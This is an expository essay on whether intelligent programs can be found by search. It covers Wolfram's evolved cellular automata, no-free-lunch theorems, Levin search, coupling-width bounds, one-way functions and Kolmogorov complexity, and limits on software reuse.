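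A library of routines helps only if the next problem resembles earlier ones. Chollet expects that it usually will. He imagines AI systems around the world adding routines to a shared library whenever they write similar code for different tasks, so that any problem would have to be solved only once. Programmers already do this by hand when they publish code for others to reuse.

A recent experiment tried this on a small scale. Matthew Siper, Ahmed Khalifa and Julian Togelius had a language model write Python programs that generate video game levels (Fukai 2026, *Siper ら* ["Siper and colleagues"]). The system ran and scored each program, then asked the model to rewrite the best ones. One version also extracted parts that successful programs shared and stored them in a library for reuse. Across 160 runs on four games, including Sokoban and Lode Runner, the version with the library always ended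 with the higher score. The reported p-value of 0.008 is consistent with eight out of eight comparisons favoring the library, so the 160 runs probably amount to a small number of independent comparisons. The result supports reuse between programs that do nearly the same job, but a library of level-building routines may not help with other tasks.

It is also unclear how long the savings can continue. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* considers a machine that builds a smarter version of itself, which then does the same, and calls the returns on this reinvestment the key issue. Each improvement might make the next one easier, or the easy ones might run out. One reason for caution, from his earlier essay, is that although major insights have often led to others, you can't repeat what Newton did and get a second calculus twice as powerful.

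### From useful programs to intelligent ones

Häggström's argument from software refutes the claim that program space has no structure at all, but it doesn't show that the structure extends to intelligent programs. Simon's defective safe could contain a second safe with ten dials that don't click. A burglar who opens the outer door after 500 attempts may feel confident about safes in general, but the inner door will still take 50 billion billion attempts.

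The useful programs we know of are also a biased sample, because they are all programs that people were able to write. Simon's explanation for the abundance of nearly decomposable systems implies the same kind of bias. If search finds only things with stable intermediate forms, then everything it has found will have them, whatever the rest of the space is like. We therefore can't infer from even a long list of successes how much we have missed.

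Chollet's hypothesis is that the world consists of recurring patterns, so programs that deal with different parts of the world should have parts in common. An intelligent program, in his sense, finds these patterns and recombines them. This also doesn't imply that such a program shares many parts with the ones we already have. For example, a routine that sorts names may be nearly identical to one that sorts prices, but knowing how to write them doesn't help much in writing a program that could invent sorting.

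One of Häggström's readers, a mathematician, tried to supply the missing step. Mathematicians assume that anyone can in principle understand any result that anyone has proved. A superintelligence might find a proof that no human would have found, but it could still explain the proof to us in ordinary mathematics. The reader concludes that all mathematical reasoning probably rests on a rather short core program, from which people could explore the library and eventually reach the monster. The core would need to handle only mathematics, because writing and analysing programs is mathematical work.

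Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so a short program that can follow every argument might still be very bad at inventing any. A short program can also be hard to find. There are 2^1,000 strings of 1,000 bits, and without structure the right program could be any of them.

Häggström also mentions the human brain, which is better evidence than a web browser because it is an example of what people are searching for. It arose through a long series of brains that each worked, and Simon's argument suggests that evolution wouldn't have had time to produce it without stable intermediate forms. So at least one kind of intelligence can be reached in stages, without getting every part right at once. But this doesn't answer Husfeldt's objection that nobody knows how to follow evolution's path efficiently. And since that path has so far led only to human brains, it may not continue to anything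 much smarter.

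## The view that capable programs are common but cannot be understood part by part

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), the physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram is as confident as Häggström that a search can find useful programs, but he doesn't think those programs need to have parts that make sense. He argues that even very simple programs behave in rich and varied ways. If you keep making small changes and testing the results, you will usually find a program that does what you want, but you probably won't be able to say how it works. So a search might produce an intelligent program without teaching anyone how to design another.

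### Rule 30

Wolfram's evidence comes mainly from cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each with one of a few colours. At each step, all the cells update together, and a fixed table gives each cell's next colour based on its current colour and those of its neighbours.

With two colours, 0 and 1, and one neighbour on each side, the table has eight entries, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible tables. This one is Rule 30:

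| Left, middle and right cell | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New middle cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row, 00011110, is the number 30 in binary. Starting from a single 1, the rule produces these rows:

| Step | Cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | `00000100000` |
| 1 | `00001110000` |
| 2 | `00011001000` |
| 3 | `00110111100` |
| 4 | `01100100010` |
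| 5 | `11011110111` |

For example, the middle cell at step 2 is 0 because the three cells above it are 111. The middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 and continues without any obvious pattern. In *Towards a Theory of Bugs*, Wolfram counts Rule 30 among his earliest big surprises. He was going through the simplest automata, which all seemed to behave very regularly until he got to this one.

### Computational irreducibility

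Part of Rule 30's future is easy to predict. From step 2 onwards, the fourth digit from the left edge of the pattern goes 0, 1, 0, 1. You can show from the table that it alternates forever, so it will be 0 at step one million. The middle column has no such obvious pattern, and the straightforward way to find its value at step one million is to run the rule a million times.

Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no way to find out what it will do much faster than by running every step. He expects such processes to be very common because of his principle of computational equivalence, which holds that almost any process whose behaviour isn't obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as those of any other process. If so, a method for predicting a complicated automaton is no more powerful than the automaton itself, and in general can't produce the result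 much faster.

The principle is a generalisation from many computer experiments, not a theorem. In *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?*, Wolfram (2024) calls most of the automata he studies only "presumably" irreducible. His reason can be seen in one of them, whose pattern alternates between repetitive and random-looking stretches, then dies out after 10,863 steps without obvious warning.

Wolfram also holds that every irreducible process has some predictable features, such as the left edge of Rule 30. He calls these features pockets of reducibility, and says that whenever we explain something by a mechanism, we have found one. A program with few of them would therefore have few parts that anyone could describe.

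### Evolving an automaton

Wolfram modelled biological evolution with three-colour cellular automata. The rule table corresponds to the genome, and the pattern that grows from a single coloured cell corresponds to the organism. The table has 27 entries, one of which he fixed so that empty space stays empty. The other 26 allow about 2.5 trillion tables, and there are 52 ways to change a single entry.

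The search starts from a table that makes every pattern die immediately. It changes one entry at random and keeps the change if the pattern lives at least as long as before, but not forever. It routinely found elaborate, long-lived patterns, with lifetimes such as 107, 162 and 723 steps.

Many of the accepted changes had no visible effect. One evolved table used only 18 of its 26 entries, so all 6,561 ways of filling in the other eight give the same pattern. These neutral changes were essential to the search because they accumulated until one more change made a difference. When Wolfram accepted only single changes that lengthened the pattern's life, the search got stuck after one step.

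In some smaller spaces he could compare this method with exhaustive search. One contained 524,288 symmetric two-colour rules, in which each cell depends on two neighbours on either side. The patterns that eventually die out take 77 different forms, and evolution can reach all but two of them. If the rules don't have to be symmetric, there are about two billion, and evolution never finds a pattern that lives longer than one step, though exhaustive search finds one that lives for 308.

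Wolfram also tried to evolve patterns that lived for *exactly* 50 steps. With three colours, the search usually got stuck close to 50, although many three-colour rules have that exact lifetime. With four colours, most runs succeeded, even though there are about 10^38 rules, more than 10^25 times as many. A larger space makes Husfeldt's exhaustive search hopeless, but it made this search easier because a larger rule table offers more possible changes at every step.

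Wolfram's explanation is that irreducibility makes the effects of these changes more or less random, so it's unlikely that all of them make things worse. But randomness can't be the whole explanation. If every table had an independent random score and the search had reached one in the top millionth, the chance that any of its 52 neighbours was better would be only about 1 in 19,000. Wolfram agrees that the scores also need some regularity, so his results partly support Häggström's view that program space has structure.

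### Training a rule array

A few months later, Wolfram tried the same method on a very simple relative of a neural network. Training an ordinary network adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its units affect one another. In Wolfram's "rule array", zeros and ones pass from top to bottom through a grid, and each position uses one of two simple rules. Each training step switches the rule at one random position and keeps the switch if the errors don't increase.

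One task was to learn a function whose value jumps between a few levels. The position of a black cell represented the input in the top row and the answer in the bottom row. After 50,000 mutations, an array came close to computing the function, and other runs nearly always succeeded too. A search that always made the single best change soon got stuck, so it did much worse than one that accepted random changes.

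The trained arrays looked messy and differed from run to run. For comparison, Wolfram used ordinary engineering to build an array that computes Rule 30's table. Under this rule, the new cell is 1 when left + middle + right + (middle × right) is odd, and you can follow each term through the engineered array. The arrays that evolution found were considerably smaller, but they had no structure he could read.

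He concludes that training picks out some complicated process that happens to give the right results, rather than building a mechanism for the task. He compares this to building a wall from stones that are lying around instead of making bricks to fit. The only explanation for the wall's particular pattern is that those were the stones available. He therefore expects no general theory that explains in human terms how trained networks work, and probably none for brains either.

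### Signs of mechanism in later experiments

Wolfram's later experiments narrow this conclusion. *What's Special about Life?* (Wolfram, 2025) describes evolving four-colour automata towards simple goals, such as producing three equal blocks of red, blue and yellow after 50 steps. Only a small fraction of runs reached this goal exactly, and one that did took about 4,000 mutations. In that run, the automaton's behaviour became complicated early in the search, but the final solution was almost completely simple.

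Rules that evolved for a purpose showed repeated motifs and some modularity, which is rare in rules chosen at random. Wolfram now describes evolved programs as mixtures of small mechanisms and irreducible behaviour. The proportions depend on the goal. Most of the automata he evolved to live for exactly 50 steps still worked for no obvious reason.

When the goal was to have equal numbers of all four colours at step 50, many solutions met it then but not right before or after, and changing one cell usually ruined the result. Wolfram then required each accepted mutation to still work under small disturbances. The exact solutions that survived this test looked simple. That's a problem for the 2024 view, because people generally want programs that keep working when conditions change a little.

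The experiments in *Games between Programs* (Wolfram 2026) also had mixed results. In each round, two players each choose one of two moves. One wins if the moves match, and the other wins if they differ. Each player is a small machine whose internal state determines its next move and changes in response to the opponent's moves. Wolfram evolved a ten-state machine that eventually beat all 22 distinct two-state machines. It used different groups of states, which he calls "specialized parts", against different opponents. Even so, he says there is usually no obvious way to describe how evolved strategies work.

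### What someone could copy

If Wolfram's 2024 conclusion is right, a trained rule array has no part or principle that anyone can identify and reuse in a new design. Building by analogy would then fail, though score-guided search could still succeed. Several solutions to the same problem don't help much if each works differently. You can still copy a whole program or use it as the starting point for another search.

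Wolfram's automata also show that gradual improvement doesn't require modular parts. They had the stable intermediate forms that Simon's argument requires, since every accepted table produced a viable pattern. But each form was a complete table that the next mutation altered, rather than a component of something larger, as Hora's ten-part units were. The human brain could have evolved in the same way, in which case mapping it might give engineers nothing to reuse except the whole brain.

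Wolfram thinks that requiring programs to be understandable would probably rule out the kind of success machine learning has had. His Rule 30 example doesn't support so strong a claim, because the readable array performed the same task as the messy ones and only took up more space.

Wolfram also argues that when people write software, a good programming language gives them reusable building blocks that do things they want and understand, so a short program can achieve a lot. He sells such a language and so has a financial interest in the claim, but the success of ordinary software supports it.

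### Rich behaviour and useful behaviour

One objection is that a program can be very complicated and still useless. Rule 30's middle column looks like a record of coin tosses, and random-looking output does not make a program intelligent. Wolfram agrees that nearly all possible programs do nothing people want, but his view requires only enough exceptions for a search to find. He has counted such exceptions for one easy task, using small Turing machines that add one to a number.

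| Internal states | Possible machines | Machines that add one | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,096 | 17 | 1 in 241 |
| 3 | 2,985,984 | 8,934 | 1 in 334 |
| 4 | about 4.3 billion | more than 9 million | about 1 in 475 |

From the first row to the last, the number of machines grows about a millionfold, but the share that can do the job only halves, so useful programs are common in this case.

Adding one is a very easy task, however, and success is much rarer with harder goals. In some of the spaces Wolfram searched, the number of rules with a given lifetime fell roughly as the lifetime to the power of −3.5. Doubling the required lifetime therefore makes suitable rules about eleven times rarer.

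Wolfram's shares for Turing machines also don't apply to other languages. Zenil (2021), in *A Computable Piece of Uncomputable Art whose Expansion May Explain the Universe*, supports searching program space, but points out that the space is infinite and that most programs never finish running. Some languages generate interesting programs much sooner than others.

A search can also fail when a solution certainly exists. Wolfram used the output of randomly chosen automata as targets, so at least one rule could produce each target. Evolution easily found a rule that reproduced a simple pattern, but when the pattern was complicated, many errors usually remained after 10,000 steps. In the games, Wolfram found that the most successful cellular automata tended to behave simply, while success among three-state machines was not strongly related to complexity.

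His answer is that evolution and machine learning succeed because their goals are computationally simple, even if the processes that achieve them are not. For instance, an organism has to survive and reproduce, but it doesn't have to generate a particular complex sequence such as the middle column of Rule 30. This leaves open whether a simple test for intelligence exists that rewards partial progress all the way to the goal.

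### From toy problems to large ones

Surviving for 50 steps is also a much simpler task than holding a conversation. Mindplex's *Rethinking Machine Learning* calls for tests that compare the minimal models with modern deep learning on performance, data and computing power. Wolfram replies in effect that the details of the system hardly matter, because automata, rule arrays and neural networks all learn in much the same way. He thinks models like his may become the basis of practical machine learning, but similar results from several toy systems are weak evidence of how such models would perform on much larger tasks.

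His own results give some reason for caution. He built a tiny transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and trained it to continue a curve. It could extend a sine wave well beyond its training data, but failed on a more complicated curve. He also says larger pieces of irreducible computation are harder to build up through small changes.

Large neural networks such as GPT are much better evidence that search can work at scale. But their success doesn't show that they lack readable parts. Finding that out requires studying the networks themselves.

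A mechanism can also be easy to miss, as Wolfram found with an automaton that doubles the length of a block of coloured cells. Its pattern looks complicated, and he wondered whether it would fail for some long block. Then he noticed that a white boundary either stays in place or moves left, so the pattern can't spread beyond it, and that the cells inside follow a simpler two-colour rule. This let him show that the automaton works for blocks of every length.

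## What has been proved about the cost of searching for a program

Once Wolfram had noticed the white boundary in his doubling automaton, he no longer needed to test it on longer and longer blocks. The three views disagree about how often knowledge can replace search in this way for intelligent programs. Several theorems set limits on what a search can do without such knowledge, and on how much searching a given amount of knowledge can save.

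### The no-free-lunch theorems

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider a finite set X of candidates and a finite set Y of possible scores. A problem f is any assignment of a score to every candidate, so there are |Y|^|X| problems. A search algorithm is a rule that picks the next untested candidate on the basis of the candidates and scores seen so far. For any two algorithms a and b, any number of tests m and any sequence of scores d, they prove that

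Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b),

where both sums run over all problems f, and P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that algorithm a sees the scores d in its first m tests on f.

Suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, and each scores 0 or 1. There are then eight possible problems, one for each combination of scores. One searcher tests A and then B. Another tests A, then B if A scored 1 or C if A scored 0. Each searcher gets two ones in exactly two of the eight problems, and every other pair of scores also comes up in exactly two. Using A's score to choose the second test gains nothing, because across all eight problems A's score carries no information about the other two.

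So any measure of success that depends only on the scores found during the search has the same average for every algorithm. If you want the highest score, moving towards lower scores works as well on average as moving towards higher ones. A second theorem shows the same for problems whose scores change during the search, when the results are averaged over all the ways the scores could change.

The theorems cover only searches that rely solely on candidates' scores. Wolpert and Macready explicitly exclude branch and bound, which rules out whole groups of candidates by examining how a partial solution's score is calculated.

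A version for learning from examples appears in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011). If every way of labelling the examples is equally likely, every learner has an expected error of (|Y| − 1)/|Y|, where |Y| is now the number of possible labels. That is 50% for two labels and 90% for ten, no better than guessing.

### Almost every problem is random

An average can hide a lot of variation between problems. In *Optimization Is Easy and Learning Is Hard In the Typical Function* (2000), English uses the counting argument to show what individual problems are like. He writes a problem as one long string that lists every candidate's score. With 2^32 candidates and 32-bit scores, the string has about 137 billion bits, and fewer than 1 in 2^134,000,000 such strings can be compressed by even a tenth of a percent. Nearly every problem is therefore close to algorithmically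 random, and the scores you have seen give you almost no help in predicting the rest.

This is very bad for a learner, who has to predict the unseen values. With 65 possible values, a learner that beats chance by one part in a thousand is eight standard deviations above the average. A searcher who only wants a good score does fine, because good scores are scattered evenly. A million tests, in any order, will find a score in the top 1 in 100,000 in all but about one of every 22,000 attempts. But a million tests don't help a searcher who needs a program as rare as one in 2^100.

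Problems with very short descriptions can be the hardest to search. English's example is a function that gives one candidate a good score and all the others the same bad score. If the good candidate has a very short description, so does the function, but a searcher who doesn't know the function's description has to test half the candidates on average.

The score table for a real programming task is far from typical. For all programs of 1,000 bits and a task with an automatic test and a time limit, the table has 2^1,000 entries, but a fairly short program can generate it by running each candidate and recording the score. Tables with such short descriptions are a tiny fraction of all possible tables and barely affect the average, so the no-free-lunch theorems can't show that a search for useful programs is hopeless. But English's example shows that a short description of the scores doesn't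 make the search easy either.

Wolpert and Macready proved that an algorithm's average performance depends on how well it is aligned with the distribution of problems it faces. They didn't claim that search is hopeless, and they later presented their theorems as a reason to use knowledge about the particular problem.

The problems people face seem to share structure. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets. The labels can be recovered from a network's predictions and a record of its mistakes. For most datasets, storing the network and that record took far less space than listing the labels, which would almost never be possible if the labels were random. The researchers also rearranged tables of data, such as airline delays, into images and trained networks designed for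 photographs on them. The networks still learned, with mathematical guarantees that they would do better than chance, although the tables had no spatial structure.

Özkural (2018), in *Zeta Distribution and Transfer Learning Problem*, describes the no-free-lunch world as one of "random typing", in which every new problem needs an independent random program and experience never helps. He considers this wildly unrealistic and proposes another distribution, in which the k-th program on a list turns up with probability roughly proportional to 1/k. He calculates that a search through the first trillion programs would then take about four billion times the longest running time, which he calls feasible. Rejecting the random-typing model is reasonable, but his replacement doesn't make search fast. With the exponent he uses, those trillion programs account for less than 3% of all problems, and the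 average search time over all problems is infinite.

### Levin search

In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a way of trying all programs that never gets stuck on one that runs for too long. Hutter introduces it with two algorithms for the same problem. If you don't know which is faster, run both at half speed and stop when either finds the answer, which at worst doubles the time. Levin search does this with every program at once, and gives shorter programs more time. One way to organise it is in rounds:

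1. In round i, take every program p of at most i bits, where |p| is its length.
2. Run it for 2^(i − |p|) steps. A program that is one bit shorter gets twice as many steps.
3. Check the output of every program that has finished. If none solves the problem, go on to round i + 1.

The programs must be written so that none is the beginning of another. The fractions 2^−|p| then add up to at most 1, so round i takes at most 2^i steps. If p solves the problem in t(p) steps, the search finds a solution by round |p| + log₂ t(p), rounded up. All the rounds together take fewer than 4 × 2^|p| × t(p) steps, plus the time for checking.

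For a 30-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps, 2^|p| × t(p) is about 10^12 steps, which would take 18 minutes at a billion steps a second. For a 100-bit program with the same running time, the steps would take 40 million billion years.

Levin search doesn't require knowing the program's length or running time in advance, and the bound holds for whichever solution makes it lowest. If a 1,000-bit program solves every problem of a certain kind quickly, Levin search is at most about 10^301 times slower than that program. Theorists still call the search optimal, because this factor stays constant however large the problems get. Hutter says such constants make the method unusable in this form. Levin search also needs a fast way to check answers, and nobody has a quick, reliable test for general intelligence. According to Özkural, Levin doesn't think his search can solve any realistic problem.

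### Coupling width

Levin's bound leaves open whether some other search could avoid the factor of 2^|p|. *The program is still there* (Silva, 2026) examines score-guided searches, which include Levin search. In its model, a program has a fixed outline and some open fields, each with d possible values. A field might specify which operation to perform or which register (a storage place for one number) to read. The score is the number of terms of a target sequence that a candidate program reproduces.

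The search starts from a poor candidate called the baseline. A set of fields is coupled if changing only some of them never affects the score, but some change to all of them at once raises it. The coupling width κ is the size of the largest coupled set.

To raise the score, the searcher has to change all κ fields. Each has d − 1 other values, so there are (d − 1)^κ combinations, of which m succeed. Until the search reaches one of these, every test may return the baseline score. In the worst case, the successful combinations come last, and finding one takes (d − 1)^κ − m + 1 tests. Choosing at random still takes at least a constant times (d − 1)^κ/m tests on average. With 53 operations to choose from, five coupled fields give 418 million combinations and ten give 1.7 × 10^17.

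This bound doesn't depend on any unproven assumption. But it is a worst case over all the scores that fit a given coupling width, so a particular search may finish sooner, either by luck or because its score is easier.

Silva also shows that real programs can be this hard to find. In one class of programs, each of k hidden fields names one of two registers, one containing 0 and the other 1. The program starts with a known number x. For each field in turn, it doubles the number and subtracts the content of the named register. After k steps the result is 2^k × x − v, where v is the number the fields spell in binary.

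Suppose x is 5 and the three hidden fields are 1, 0, 1. The number goes from 5 to 9 to 18 to 35, which is the first term of the sequence. Silva takes the remainder after division by a large prime to rule out accidental matches, but that makes no difference here. A wrong guess of 1, 0, 0 gives 36, which is off by one, but only exact matches count, so it scores zero like every other wrong guess. The search needs (2^k + 1)/2 tests on average for k fields, which is 4.5 for three fields and 6.3 × 10^29 for a hundred.

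Someone who knows the outline of the program can work out the fields from the first term. Since 8 × 5 − 35 = 5, and 5 in binary is 101, the fields are 1, 0, 1. This takes a few operations per field. The search is difficult only because the score leaves out most of the information in the data. If the score measured how far the output was from the target, one test with all the fields set to 0 would reveal v.

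In a second class of programs, extra outputs let the score show when each successive block of κ fields is right. With 100 hidden fields, the best possible search then needs this many tests:

| Coupling width | Average number of tests |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51 |
| 5 | 311 |
| 10 | 5,116 |
| 20 | 2.6 million |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10^15 |
| 100 | 6.3 × 10^29 |

The registers, the operations and the number of hidden digits are the same in every row.

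Silva's proofs also help to explain why modularity matters. Two fields interact if changing one alters how much a change to the other affects the score. In a coupled set, every field must interact with every other, so if fields interact only within modules of five fields, the coupling width is at most five. But which fields interact depends on the score as well as the program. If the score measures only whether the whole program works, fields in separate modules interact too.

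A small coupling width doesn't guarantee an easy search, because the score can still fall on the way to a solution. Nobody knows the coupling width of the search for an intelligent program. Silva proves that even when the score function is written out, finding its coupling width is in general NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check.

### How much search knowledge can save

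Someone who knows part of the answer can restate the problem so that fewer fields are coupled. Silva's conservation law limits the savings:

K(restatement) + log₂(remaining tests) ≥ r × K(s) − a small term.

Here K is Kolmogorov complexity, s is the target sequence, and r is log₂(d − 1)/log₂ d, which is 0.995 when each field has 54 options. Each bit of knowledge can therefore at best halve the number of tests.

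The reason is a form of the counting argument. Suppose the shortest program for a target has 60 bits, and ten bits of knowledge reduced the search to a million candidates. You could then describe the target by giving those ten bits and its position among the million, which takes another 20 bits. That description would have only 30 bits, which contradicts the assumption that the shortest has 60. English had proved a similar result, that a search program can supply roughly no more information about a problem than the program's own length.

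With no knowledge, the limit is close to 2^K(s) tests when there are many operations to choose from. This is the exponential factor in Levin's bound, so no other score-guided search can avoid it in the worst case.

The law holds only under strict conditions. The score must be all or nothing, and only one program may generate the target. The restatement must be of moderate size and preserve the scores, the coupling and the single solution. Most importantly, describing the solution must take as many bits as picking a candidate from the whole space, so the solution can't contain any pattern that a searcher could exploit.

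Another of Silva's examples shows what happens without this last condition. Every slot of a program adds some number, and the solution uses the largest available number in each. The score stays flat until all the slots are right, so the coupling is as wide as it can be. But if you first try programs that use the same operation in every slot, you need at most one test for each operation. Silva acknowledges that these programs aren't hard to find. Häggström is in effect betting that intelligent programs have enough patterns of this kind, while Husfeldt's view is closer to a bet that the patterns wouldn't help us.

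The law also applies to one problem at a time. It doesn't count the work of acquiring knowledge, which you can reuse on the next problem. This matters a great deal for large programs. Suppose an intelligent program took a billion bits to describe, the amount of storage that Turing guessed it would need, and each failed test showed only that the candidate was wrong. A search with 10^18 tests would contribute about 60 of those bits. Nearly all the rest would have to come from other sources, such as data, earlier programs or the study of brains. A search could contribute more bits with the same number of tests if the score were more informative, as with the 100 yes-or-no choices that it could settle one by one.

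### A program that finds programs

Silva built a system called OMNIS that searches for a program that generates a given sequence. It has 18 basic operations and carries nothing over from one sequence to the next. It succeeds if it finds a program shorter than the data it reproduces and also predicts a block of later terms that it hasn't seen. With ten minutes for each sequence on one Apple M2 computer, it succeeded on 2,383 of 3,914 sequences, or 61%.

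Many of these sequences are identical, however. The 256 simplest cellular automata, for example, produce only 35 different middle columns. OMNIS found programs for 244 of the automata, which cover 29 of the 35 columns. The whole collection contains only 2,095 distinct sequences, and OMNIS solved 606 of them, or 29%.

OMNIS found a 74.5-bit program for the middle column of the cellular automaton Rule 30 and correctly predicted the last 125 of 500 terms. The program updates a 512-bit number by operating on all its bits at once and then reads off one bit, so it doesn't shorten the computation. Silva had also used Rule 30 as one of 14 reference cases when developing the system. Still, trying all programs of 74.5 bits at a billion per second would take more than 800,000 years.

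The saving came from Silva's knowledge of which kinds of programs are useful. OMNIS divides its time among several strategies, each for a different region of program space. About 54% of the successes came from short programs that calculate each term from earlier ones, and another 34% from rules that work on the digits of a term's position. When Silva shuffled the terms of 201 varied sequences, OMNIS found nothing in any of them.

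The experiment is weaker evidence for the exponential bound. Nearly every sequence was either solved well before the ten-minute limit or not solved at all, which Silva takes as a sign of the barrier. But the timing also depends on the order and deadlines of the strategies, and among programs of the same kind, longer ones took only slightly more time to find.

One strategy works out how a program's operations connect without using scores. It is fast, but there are many programs it can never find. Silva proves that if one-way functions exist, every fast method will miss some programs.

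### One-way functions

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. For example, multiplying two large primes is quick, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. Digital signatures and secure encryption with a shared secret key are possible only if one-way functions exist.

Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that the existence of one-way functions is equivalent to a statement about finding short programs. Let K^t(x) be the length of the shortest program that produces the string x within t steps, where t depends on the length of x. Unlike ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, K^t(x) is computable, because you can run every short program for t steps. The statement concerns whether there is a much faster way to compute it.

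Liu and Pass prove that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given n-bit string within t(n) steps, is mildly hard on average. Mildly hard means that for some polynomial p, every efficient algorithm, including randomized ones, gets K^t wrong for at least 1 in p(n) of all n-bit strings once n is large enough. The result holds for any polynomial time limit t(n) of at least (1 + ε)n, where ε is a positive constant, and it also holds if the task is to find the shortest program itself.

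Half of the proof uses a function whose input is a program and its length, and whose output is that length and whatever the program prints within t steps. Computing it only requires running the program. Reversing it requires finding a program of a given length that prints a given string within t steps. If you could do that reliably, you could find the shortest such program by trying lengths 1, 2, 3 and so on. So if finding shortest programs is hard, this function is hard to reverse.

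The other half relies on pseudorandom generators, which can be built from one-way functions. These are fast programs that stretch a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can tell from coin tosses. The string has a short description, the generator plus the seed. A method that reliably found such descriptions could tell the string from real coin tosses, which almost never have a short description.

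Silva shows that if one-way functions exist, there are families of N-bit strings that all have fast programs of about √N bits, yet no efficient method has more than a negligible chance of finding even a fast program of N/2 bits. For million-bit strings, that would mean fast programs of about a thousand bits exist, but an efficient search that sees the whole string has almost no chance of finding even one of half a million bits.

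If P = NP, by contrast, you could efficiently find the shortest fast program that prints a given string. You would answer questions such as "Is there a fast program of at most 1,000 bits that prints this string and begins with 0?" and work out the program one bit at a time, as the burglar opens Simon's clicking safe. So a proof that one-way functions exist would also prove that P ≠ NP. The reverse isn't known, since P ≠ NP guarantees only that some instances are hard, not that anyone can generate them.

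Both questions were still open in November 2026, when Silva assumed that one-way functions exist. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (June 2026) likewise restates Liu and Pass's theorem as an equivalence rather than a proof of either side.

Liu and Pass's theorem also concerns strings drawn uniformly at random. By the counting argument, answering "n bits" for the complexity of such an n-bit string is almost always close to correct. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) describes later results that link one-way functions to Kolmogorov complexity under other distributions that a computer can sample from efficiently. None of these results is specifically about the sequences that people or nature produce.

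### Training a network with three units

There are similar results about learning. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training a neural network can be hard even if it has only three units. Two units read the input, and the third combines their outputs. Each unit outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. The problem is to decide whether any choice of weights gets every example in a given list right. This problem is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. If P ≠ NP, no efficient training method works for every list of examples.

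Part of the difficulty comes from allowing so few units. If the inputs are strings of zeros and ones, you can add one unit for each example whose answer is 1 and set its weights so that it responds only to that example. This network fits every example without any search. It is a lookup table and predicts nothing useful about new inputs, but it shows that finding a network that fits can become easier when the space of networks gets larger, as happened with Wolfram's automata.

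Some limits hold even for bigger networks. If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom functions, which are short, fast programs with a secret key. Without the key, no efficient method can predict the output for a new input noticeably better than by guessing, however many examples it has time to read.

### Do these results support Husfeldt?

They support the general form of his claim. If one-way functions exist, as most cryptographers believe, there are short, fast programs that no efficient method can find, even given their complete output. So even if a superintelligent program exists, that alone is no reason to expect anyone to find it.

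But nobody has shown that an intelligent program is one of these unfindable programs. The programs in Silva's theorem are unfindable because each contains a long random seed, which a generator mixes so thoroughly that no efficient test can detect any trace of it in the output. Cryptographers design functions to do this, and many of their attempts have failed. The theorem would apply to a mind only if the mind depended on something like this hidden seed. The human brain apparently doesn't, because if it did, evolution could hardly have reached it by keeping small changes that worked.

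Worst-case results are even less of an obstacle. Liu and Pass mention a version of the problem with switches and conditions in which each condition involves three switches. This version is NP-complete, but if the conditions are chosen at random and there are 1,000 times as many of them as switches, almost certainly no setting satisfies them all. A program that always answers "no" is therefore nearly always right in such cases.

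Häggström makes this point when he replies that people do plenty of wonderful things without an efficient method for every hard problem. Engineers routinely check chip designs by solving switch problems with millions of conditions, and people train networks with billions of weights despite Blum and Rivest's theorem. The cases they care about have structure that the worst cases lack.

Husfeldt could fairly answer that those engineers know exactly what counts as a solution. Even if a proof that P = NP provided a practical algorithm, someone would have to write a test for superintelligence before the algorithm could find one.

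To get from these theorems to his conclusion, Husfeldt would need to show that the available scores leave many choices coupled, and that data, existing programs and brains provide too little knowledge to compensate. His 2015 essay doesn't try to show either point, and the later theorems don't prove either one.

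## How repetitive and modular human-written software is

An existing program can help someone write a new one only if the two have something in common. In *Software Libraries and Their Reuse* (2005), the computer scientist Todd Veldhuizen worked out a limit on how much of a new program can come from existing code. Other researchers have since measured how repetitive real code is.

### How much a library can supply

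A library is a collection of ready-made routines that programs can call. Enthusiasts of software reuse expected programmers to assemble applications from large existing components, and when this didn't happen, many blamed poor tools or the lack of a "culture of reuse". Veldhuizen thinks the main limit on reuse is the variety of programs people want.

He treats a problem domain, such as accounting, as a probability distribution over compiled programs that use no library. Each program w has a probability p(w) that someone working in the domain will set out to write it. Among programs of up to s bits, the entropy of this distribution is

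−Σ p(w) log₂ p(w),

which is roughly the average number of bits it takes to specify the program someone wants. If all programs are equally likely, the entropy is about s bits, and if everyone wants the same program, it is zero. Veldhuizen's parameter H is the entropy divided by s, for very large s, so it lies between 0 and 1.

If the programmers have a library, they can write a shorter program that calls it, and anyone with the library can expand the short version back into the full one. The short version must therefore contain enough information to distinguish the full program from the others people might want. By a theorem of Claude Shannon's, that takes at least Hs bits on average, so the library can save at most (1 − H)s bits on average, or a fraction 1 − H of the full length.

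Suppose a domain contains 2^300,000 equally likely programs of a million bits each. Its entropy is 300,000 bits, so H is 0.3. By the counting argument, even with a perfect library, the average program needs about 300,000 bits of new code, including the calls to the library, so the library supplies at most 70% of the program. This cuts the number of candidates in a search from 2^1,000,000 to 2^300,000, which is still far too many to search exhaustively.

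For components to be a thousand times bigger than the code that connects them, H has to be about 0.001. At the other extreme, when H is 1, the share of code that a library can supply falls towards zero as programs get longer. Veldhuizen doubts that any real domain is like that, because libraries are obviously useful.

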